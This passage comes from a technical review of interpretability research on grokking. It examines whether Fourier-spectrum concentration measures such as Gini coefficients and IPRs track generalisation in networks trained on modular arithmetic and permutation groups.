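The embedding for subtraction was as concentrated as the one for addition, but keeping only the key frequencies in the logits raised the subtraction loss from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.71, while the same test halved the loss for addition. The visible peaks therefore did not account for the whole subtraction network.

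Both measures changed at about the time test accuracy rose, but for Fourier Frequency Density this match depends partly on its threshold of one half. With a lower threshold, it started to fall only after test accuracy had reached 100%, and with a higher one it fell too early. Furuta and colleagues chose one half after seeing these results, so the match in timing is weak evidence that the measure tracks generalisation.

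Their transfer experiments support the logarithm explanation. They took a trained network, froze part of it and trained the rest on another operation. A frozen embedding from addition hindered learning multiplication, and vice versa. But when they froze the attention and neuron layers instead, and trained only a new embedding and output matrix, transfer helped in both directions. We would expect this if both networks rotate angles in the same way and differ only in how they assign angles to numbers.

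*Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) tests the basis using the changes in weights during training. Xu found the directions in which the attention weights of a two-layer transformer moved most, nudged the network along each one, and recorded how strongly its internal state changed for every input pair. For multiplication modulo 97, the strongest ordinary frequency held 5.4% of the power in the response to the leading direction. In the logarithm basis the share was 32%, compared with 2.1% for an even spread. The logarithm basis does not sharpen every spectrum, because when Xu applied it to addition as a control, the concentration fell to between 20% and 30% of its level in the ordinary basis.

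For a² + b², Xu tried five bases and none produced a dominant frequency. Since a² + b² = (a + b)² − 2ab, the network might combine addition and multiplication. Including products of the two kinds of wave raised the explained variance only from about 4% to 16%. It is still unknown whether this network has a sharp spectrum in another basis.

### What replaces sines and cosines

A group is a set with a rule for combining its elements in which every element has an inverse. The numbers modulo a prime form a group under addition, and the nonzero ones form a group under multiplication. Another example is S5, the set of 120 ways to reorder five objects, where the rule is to apply one reordering after the other. The result depends on which comes first, so no relabelling can turn the task of combining reorderings into modular addition.

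For any finite group, irreducible representations play the role of frequencies. A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements, and it is irreducible if we cannot split it into smaller ones. For modular addition, each frequency gives a representation that assigns to the number a the 2 × 2 matrix that rotates by wa, whose entries are sines and cosines. For S5, the group of reorderings of five items, the sign representation assigns +1 or −1 to each reordering, and the standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices that rearrange five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space.

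*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks store the matrices for a and b, multiply them, and compare the product with every candidate answer c. The score for c is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the product of the matrices for a, b and the inverse of c, and it is largest when c is correct. For a rotation matrix the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues is a special case.

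In a network with 128 neurons trained on S5, 119 specialised in the standard representation, 7 specialised in the sign representation, and 2 never fired. The standard representation accounted for 93% of the variance in the embeddings. With random weights, it would account for about 13%, because it covers 16 of the 120 independent directions. The largest representation covers 36, so a fair measure of concentration has to allow for these unequal sizes, which do not arise in modular addition with an odd prime.

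Only 11% of the variance in the standard neurons came from the matrix of the combined element, about the same as the a + b share in the earlier example of an addition neuron. Yet deleting that component raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55. Chughtai and colleagues found the same kind of structure in fully connected networks and transformers on seven groups. Which representations the networks learned, and how many, differed between random seeds, as the key frequencies do in addition.

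He and colleagues prove for general groups that training produces this specialisation. Under the conditions described earlier, each neuron almost surely ends up with a single irreducible representation. For groups such as S5, the neuron also narrows within that representation, because its coefficient matrix collapses to a single direction (rank one). A spectrum that measures only the energy in each representation would miss this narrowing.

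Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the group, such as the 24 reorderings that leave the fifth object in place, and its cosets are the equal-sized blocks into which it divides the whole group. They found that the input a neuron receives from each of the two reorderings was almost constant within each coset of some subgroup. The two inputs cancel when the combined reordering belongs to a particular coset, such as the reorderings that send object 1 to position 5. By combining many such neurons, the network can identify the answer without multiplying matrices.

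Stander and colleagues measured how far a neuron's input depends only on the coset by adding up the input's variance within each coset and dividing the sum by its total variance. A value near 0 means that the input depends only on the coset. They searched all 156 subgroups of S5 for the best match to each neuron. The median value was about 1 before generalisation and fell to nearly 0 as the validation loss became small. Removing every neuron with a value of 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks. They argued that their account also explains the spectra, because inputs that are constant on cosets concentrate on particular representations.

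In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found both properties in every network they examined and gave a fuller account of how the neurons fit together. They tested the account by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network, faster than by checking every input. For 45 of 100 networks trained on S5, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy. For about half, it guaranteed nothing, and many of those networks departed from the proposed mechanism. A proof based on the coset account alone gave no useful guarantee for any network.

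Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not match the coset account. The results went in the same direction as the original ones, so the interventions were weak support for that account. Concentration on a representation can therefore hold in every network while the full mechanism remains unknown in about half of them.

### Measures that need no basis

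For a task with no known group, a researcher may have no candidate basis. Effective rank does not require one, because relabelling the inputs does not change it. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, the embedding had an effective rank of 10.3 out of a possible 112, so a researcher could have seen a sign of structure without thinking of logarithms. Another approach measures how neurons work together, and a third measures how well the network's internal activity separates the answers.

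Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, measured synergy, the information that a set of neurons carries jointly but not separately. They used a quantity called O-information. For n variables,

Ω = (n − 2)H(all) + Σ [H(variable j) − H(all except j)],

where H is entropy, the uncertainty in bits. Take two coin tosses and a third variable that records whether they match. Any two of the three determine the third, but no one of them predicts another. The formula gives 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1, and negative values mean synergy. Three copies of one coin give +1, which means redundancy.

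Clauw and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 250 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 97, grouped the neurons into 10 clusters, and searched every combination of clusters for the most synergistic. With a weight decay of 2, synergy peaked before generalisation and then fell as test accuracy rose. With weaker decay, synergy rose twice, with a dip between. Networks with a weight decay of 10 or 50 never generalised and had lower synergy. They suggest that an early peak could predict grokking, but say this needs more models and statistical tests.

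Another weakness of the method is that its entropy estimate depends only on correlations between pairs of clusters after rescaling, so it would give the coin example a value of 0 and miss its synergy. The test of causation was also inconclusive. When only the high-synergy neurons were trained, they learned to generalise, but in the networks with a single synergy peak the remaining neurons did nearly as well.

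Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, divide a network into a representation (the activity just before the last layer) and a readout (the last layer, which turns this activity into logits). They measure each separately:

- **Critical dimension** describes the representation. They group its activity by the right answer and project it onto random subspaces of different sizes. The critical dimension is the smallest size at which a linear classifier can still separate the groups at least half the time. A lower value means better separation.
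- **The linear-probe gap** compares the network's accuracy with that of a new readout trained on the same activity. If the new one does better, the representation already contains information that the network's own readout does not use.
- **Alignment** measures how closely similarity between activities matches whether two inputs share an answer. A higher value on training data than on test data means that updates to the readout favour the training examples.

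They applied these measures to modular addition, S5 and sparse parity. In every combination of task and architecture, critical dimension fell substantially before test accuracy began to rise. This early fall was roughly 20 to 80% of the total on training inputs and 5 to 50% on test inputs. Alignment was higher on the training data, and the gap was usually largest between memorisation and the start of generalisation. Representations therefore improved gradually while the readout fitted the training set. This agrees with earlier evidence that networks without attention contain useful frequencies when they memorise.

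The measures also raise doubts about grokking on MNIST with enlarged initial weights and only 1,000 training images, the setup behind much of the evidence on firing sparsity. Before test accuracy rose, the linear probe became less accurate and critical dimension increased, both signs that the representation was getting worse. With standard initial weights and more data, the delay and both signs disappeared. Chou and colleagues conclude that the delay on MNIST, unlike the one in modular addition, came from a poorly set readout and a degrading representation.

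Critical dimension depends only on which inputs share an answer, so renumbering the inputs does not change it. It therefore avoids the false negative that multiplication produces in the ordinary Fourier basis, but for the same reason it cannot distinguish a network that adds numbers from one that adds their logarithms. It also does not identify components to delete, as a list of key frequencies does, so researchers cannot use it to calculate restricted loss. Chou and colleagues found that activity patterns changed in opposite ways in transformers and fully connected networks, which suggests different mechanisms, but researchers still have to examine the weights to find out what those mechanisms compute.

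## Cases where sharpness and generalisation come apart

Even in a basis that suits the task, a network with a concentrated spectrum can fail on unseen inputs, and one with a diffuse spectrum can succeed. The table sorts the clearest cases from modular addition, where the ordinary Fourier basis is the right one.

| | Generalises | Does not generalise |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated spectrum | Transformers trained with weight decay (embedding Gini 0.55 to 0.80) | A network that went back to memorising while its embeddings stayed periodic; a transformer that starts with a five-frequency embedding, before any training |
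| Diffuse spectrum | Transformers trained with dropout (embedding Gini 0.19 to 0.26) | Untrained transformers (expected Gini 0.02); fully connected networks before grokking, whose neurons have low IPRs |

Test accuracy can also overstate generalisation. The networks of He and colleagues reached about 70% test accuracy while they were still memorising, because they apply the same weights to both inputs and so give a + b and b + a the same answer. They correctly answered the test pairs whose reverse was in the training set and failed on the rest. A network belongs in the left column only if it also correctly answers pairs it has not seen in either order.

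### Diffuse embeddings that work

Nanda and colleagues trained the six dropout transformers without weight decay, three at a dropout rate of 0.2 and three at 0.5. The table compares them with the networks trained with weight decay.

| Regularisation | Networks | Embedding Gini | Neuron-logit Gini | Logit variance explained by key frequencies | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 21 | 0.55–0.80 | 0.68–0.91 | 64–99% | 10⁻⁷ to 0.065 |
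| Dropout 0.2 | 3 | 0.19–0.20 | 0.45–0.46 | 71–74% | 0.20 to 0.45 |
| Dropout 0.5 | 3 | 0.20–0.26 | 0.49–0.56 | 86–89% | below 10⁻⁸ to 0.02 |

The networks with a dropout rate of 0.2 got about 99.6% of test pairs right, but their loss of 0.45 means that they typically gave the right answer a probability of only about 64%. Those with a rate of 0.5 exceeded 99.95% accuracy, and two of them had the lowest losses of all 27 networks, although their embedding Ginis were only 0.25 and 0.26. Their losses were probably low because, without weight decay, their weights could keep growing and widening the gap between the right answer and the others.

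Part of the difference in Gini coefficient comes from how it is calculated. Suppose an embedding has 56 frequencies, with eight equal peaks and the other 48 a third as high. Its Gini coefficient is 0.19, the same as for two of the dropout networks, yet the eight peaks hold 60% of the energy, compared with 14% if all 56 frequencies were equal. The dropout embeddings are less concentrated than the others, but a Gini coefficient this low does not rule out a clear set of preferred frequencies.

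Nanda and colleagues offer two explanations, a need for redundancy and too little training, but they call both speculative. They did not test either, although longer training would check the second directly.

Doshi and colleagues found that dropout can have the opposite effect on single neurons, raising their IPRs in fully connected networks. They reason that a wide network has several neurons at each frequency and can tolerate losing one, whereas a memorised answer is fragile. The two results are compatible if dropout sharpens each neuron while the network keeps more frequencies. However, in their transformers, a small amount of dropout also raised the average IPR at the embedding, and rates above 0.1 did not help. The effect of dropout on a spectrum therefore seems to depend on the architecture and training settings.

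### A sparsity penalty that prevented grokking

Nanda and colleagues found that their transformers never grokked when trained with an l1 penalty, which penalises the weights' absolute values. They conjecture that the penalty makes the network sparse in its neurons and therefore less sparse in its frequencies.

If a list of 113 weights that follows one wave has the same sum of squares as a list with a single non-zero entry, weight decay penalises both lists equally. The wave's absolute values add up to about 9.6 times as much, though, so an l1 penalty strongly favours the list with the single entry, which has a flat Fourier spectrum.

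In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that networks with one hidden layer and the square activation generalise from substantially fewer examples if they fit the training set and their largest weight is small. They also showed that training with a small penalty on the largest weight can find such networks. In the comparison above, the wave's largest weight is about 7.5 times smaller than the single entry, so a limit on the largest weight favours waves.

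The conjecture does not hold for every network. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), a fully connected network learned addition modulo 97 from 40% of the table, and it grokked faster when the product of learning rate and penalty strength was larger, whether the penalty was l1 or on squared weights. That network multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry, so it computes from the start the products of waves that a transformer must learn to compute. The architecture, modulus and penalty strengths all differed from those of Nanda and colleagues, and any of these differences could explain the different outcome.

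Nanda and colleagues report no Gini coefficients for the failed l1 runs. The runs show that a network can fail under pressure towards sparse weights, but not that a network with a sharp spectrum can fail.

### Tuned neurons beside memorised wrong answers

A network can learn wrong training labels only by memorising them, because no rule predicts them. If it also generalises, it must contain both a memorising and a generalising solution, so it does not fit into one row of the table.

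Doshi and colleagues trained networks with 500 neurons and the square activation on half of the addition table modulo 97, with 35% of the labels replaced at random. A network that gave the correct sum for every pair would match only about 65% of the training labels.

| Weight decay | Wrong training labels | Unseen pairs | IPRs of the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Memorised | Nearly all correct | Two groups, one high and one low |
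| 5 | Partly memorised | Nearly all correct | Shifted towards high values |
| 15 | Not memorised | Nearly all correct | Low group almost gone |
| 20 | Not memorised | Correct at first, then falls to chance | Not reported |

To test what the low-IPR and high-IPR neurons do, they deleted neurons one at a time from the network trained without weight decay. Deleting the lowest-IPR neurons first reduced accuracy on the wrong labels and left test accuracy high. Deleting the highest-IPR neurons first reduced test accuracy, but the network still reproduced the wrong labels. The roles overlap, however, because the low-IPR neurons also cancel unwanted terms in the output, so deleting them can raise the test loss even when accuracy does not fall.

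Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activation and multiplies it by a learned factor, also helped networks ignore the wrong labels, but barely changed the distribution of IPRs. The network learned larger factors for the high-IPR neurons and smaller ones for the rest. An IPR histogram doesn't show this difference because it counts every neuron equally.

In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, Linyu Liu and Pinyan Lu trained ReLU networks on half the table for modulus 113, with up to 80% of the labels wrong. For each neuron, they found the strongest frequency in its output weights and removed every other frequency from all three of its weight lists. The filtered networks got almost every unseen pair right, even at 80% wrong labels. The removed part, used alone, mainly reproduced the wrong labels.

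The IPR was a poor indicator of which neurons held this structure. As the share of wrong labels rose, fewer neurons had a high IPR, although filtering could still recover the rule. Choosing neurons by IPR improved accuracy much less than filtering all of them, so neurons with low IPRs also held useful waves. For example, a neuron with 20% of its energy at one frequency and the rest spread evenly over the other 55 has an IPR of 0.05, compared with an average of 0.035 for untrained neurons, but the filter would turn it into a perfect wave.

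Liu and Lu tried a similar filter on a transformer trained on some wrong labels, keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output matrix. Test accuracy rose from 76.8% to 87.8%, while accuracy on the wrong labels fell from 100% to 36.8%. The improvement is smaller than in the fully connected networks, and they describe the result as preliminary.

The size of a neuron's weights provides information that its sharpness does not. In Wang and colleagues' networks, only a few sharply tuned neurons grew, and they did so as accuracy rose. An energy-weighted average of sharpness should therefore track generalisation more closely in those networks than a plain average would.

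### Concentration in networks that fail

A network can also start with a sharp embedding and fail to generalise. Hampton, Khan and Khan gave their transformers embeddings with only five frequencies. If the five are equally strong, these embeddings have a Gini coefficient of 0.91, higher than any trained embedding in Nanda and colleagues' table. But none of the ten runs without weight decay or the extra normalisation generalised.

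A network's activity can concentrate in a few directions without concentrating on a few frequencies. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, the spectral entropy of a fully connected control network fell, meaning its activity came to occupy fewer directions, but the network never grokked. Its final Fourier alignment was only about 0.05. The paper attributes this to a built-in tendency of fully connected networks not to form Fourier features. The control's training settings are a likelier cause, because fully connected networks formed sharply tuned waves in experiments by He and colleagues and several others.

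The network with a weight decay of 20 in Doshi and colleagues' experiment may be another case, but its spectrum is unknown. It reached 100% test accuracy, then its weights shrank towards zero and it fell back to guessing. In the late failure on MNIST, by contrast, training accuracy stayed perfect. Doshi and colleagues saw the weights collapse only with adaptive optimisers and with activation functions that, like the square, have no linear part near zero. They suggest that the gradient near the general solution shrinks faster than the weights, so it cannot balance the decay.

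However, shrinkage alone cannot explain the errors. If every weight in this kind of network shrinks by the same factor, all the logits shrink together and the highest one stays highest. The relative sizes or phases of the weights must also have changed, unless the logits became too small for the computer to tell apart. Measuring the IPRs during the fall would show whether the neurons lost their tuning.

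### Looking for a threshold

These exceptions would matter little if some threshold on the Gini coefficient separated networks that generalise from those that do not. All 27 networks in the table above generalise, so they should all fall on the same side of a good threshold.

| Threshold on embedding Gini | Weight-decay transformers that pass | Dropout transformers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 of 21 | 0 of 6 |
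| 0.6 | 17 of 21 | 0 of 6 |
| 0.5 | 21 of 21 | 0 of 6 |
| 0.15 | 21 of 21 | 6 of 6 |

A threshold of 0.15 accepts all of them and rejects an untrained embedding. But it also accepts the five-frequency embedding before training begins, as would any threshold up to 0.91. It rejects the transformer that had learned multiplication, because that model's embedding scored only 0.071 in the ordinary basis.

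A more serious gap is that these data don't show how often the Gini coefficient rises in networks that never generalise. Nanda and colleagues trained such networks, including some without weight decay and some that saw only 10% or 20% of the table, but they list Gini coefficients only for the networks that generalised. In their main run, the coefficient was already rising slowly before the test loss fell, so a network could cross a low threshold thousands of epochs before it generalised.

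A shared threshold is even harder to set across different moduli. The five transformers with modulus 53 had embedding Ginis of 0.56 to 0.67, and the five with modulus 109 had 0.68 to 0.78. Part of the gap comes from the Gini formula, which gives the same number of peaks a lower score when the modulus is smaller.

An energy share is no better a test of generalisation. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, a transformer and two fully connected networks all generalised, but only the transformer would pass a 90% threshold on the top-5 share. All three would pass at 70%, but the study reports no spectra for its failed runs, so it is unclear whether those would pass too.

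No threshold on the Gini coefficient of the embeddings could separate the networks that grokked from those that generalised at once. The transformers trained on 40% and 50% of the table grokked, and their Gini coefficients were 0.76 and 0.75. The four trained on more data generalised at once, and theirs ranged from 0.62 to 0.80.

A larger modulus removed the delay as well. With modulus 401 and 30% of the table, the network generalised at once at all six strengths of weight decay tested, from 0.3 to 8. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data, since 30% of the table is about 48,000 pairs for modulus 401 and 3,800 for modulus 113. The number of pairs is not the whole explanation, because networks trained on 10% of the larger table, about 16,000 pairs, memorised them and never generalised, while those trained on 20% generalised at once. The paper includes no spectra for these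 runs, so we can't tell how sharp the resulting networks were.

### Four networks with the same score

Four of the transformers had a neuron-logit Gini of exactly 0.80, to two decimal places. They differ widely in other respects.

| Network | Key frequencies | Logit variance explained by key frequencies | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modulus 113, 80% of the table | 38, 41 | 63.9% | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
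| Modulus 113, two layers | 14, 18, 29 | 91.8% | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Modulus 113, two layers | 4, 9, 28 | 88.5% | 0.065 |
| Modulus 53 | 10, 14, 22 | 98.1% | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ |

The two networks with two layers have the same architecture and the same Gini coefficient, but their losses differ by a factor of about 70,000. The Gini coefficient measures the shape of a spectrum, while the loss also depends on how large the weights are and how well the layers work together.

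The network trained on 80% of the table looks like the simplest because it has only two key frequencies, but those frequencies explain less of the variance in its output than in any other transformer with weight decay, all of which reached at least 84%. The two waves themselves seem to fit well, since at frequencies 38 and 41 a pure wave in a + b accounts for about 94% of the signal that the output weights take from the neurons. Most of the missing variance must then come from other output frequencies, or from the skip connection around the neurons, which the analysis leaves out.

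The network may need this extra signal. If the two waves have equal height, the right answer scores 2 and the answer three places away scores 1.85, a narrower lead than larger sets of waves give. Restricted loss would show whether two waves are enough, but the summary of these networks does not include it.

Two networks can also reach nearly the same concentration at very different speeds. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, the fully connected network with GELU generalised 26,000 steps after memorising and the one with ReLU 80,000 steps after, but their top-5 shares were almost the same. Measuring concentration when test accuracy first rises would add another uncertainty, since Truong found that a measure of compression can still be several times its final value at that point. A final measurement would not distinguish the clock method from the pizza method, because both use the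 same frequencies.
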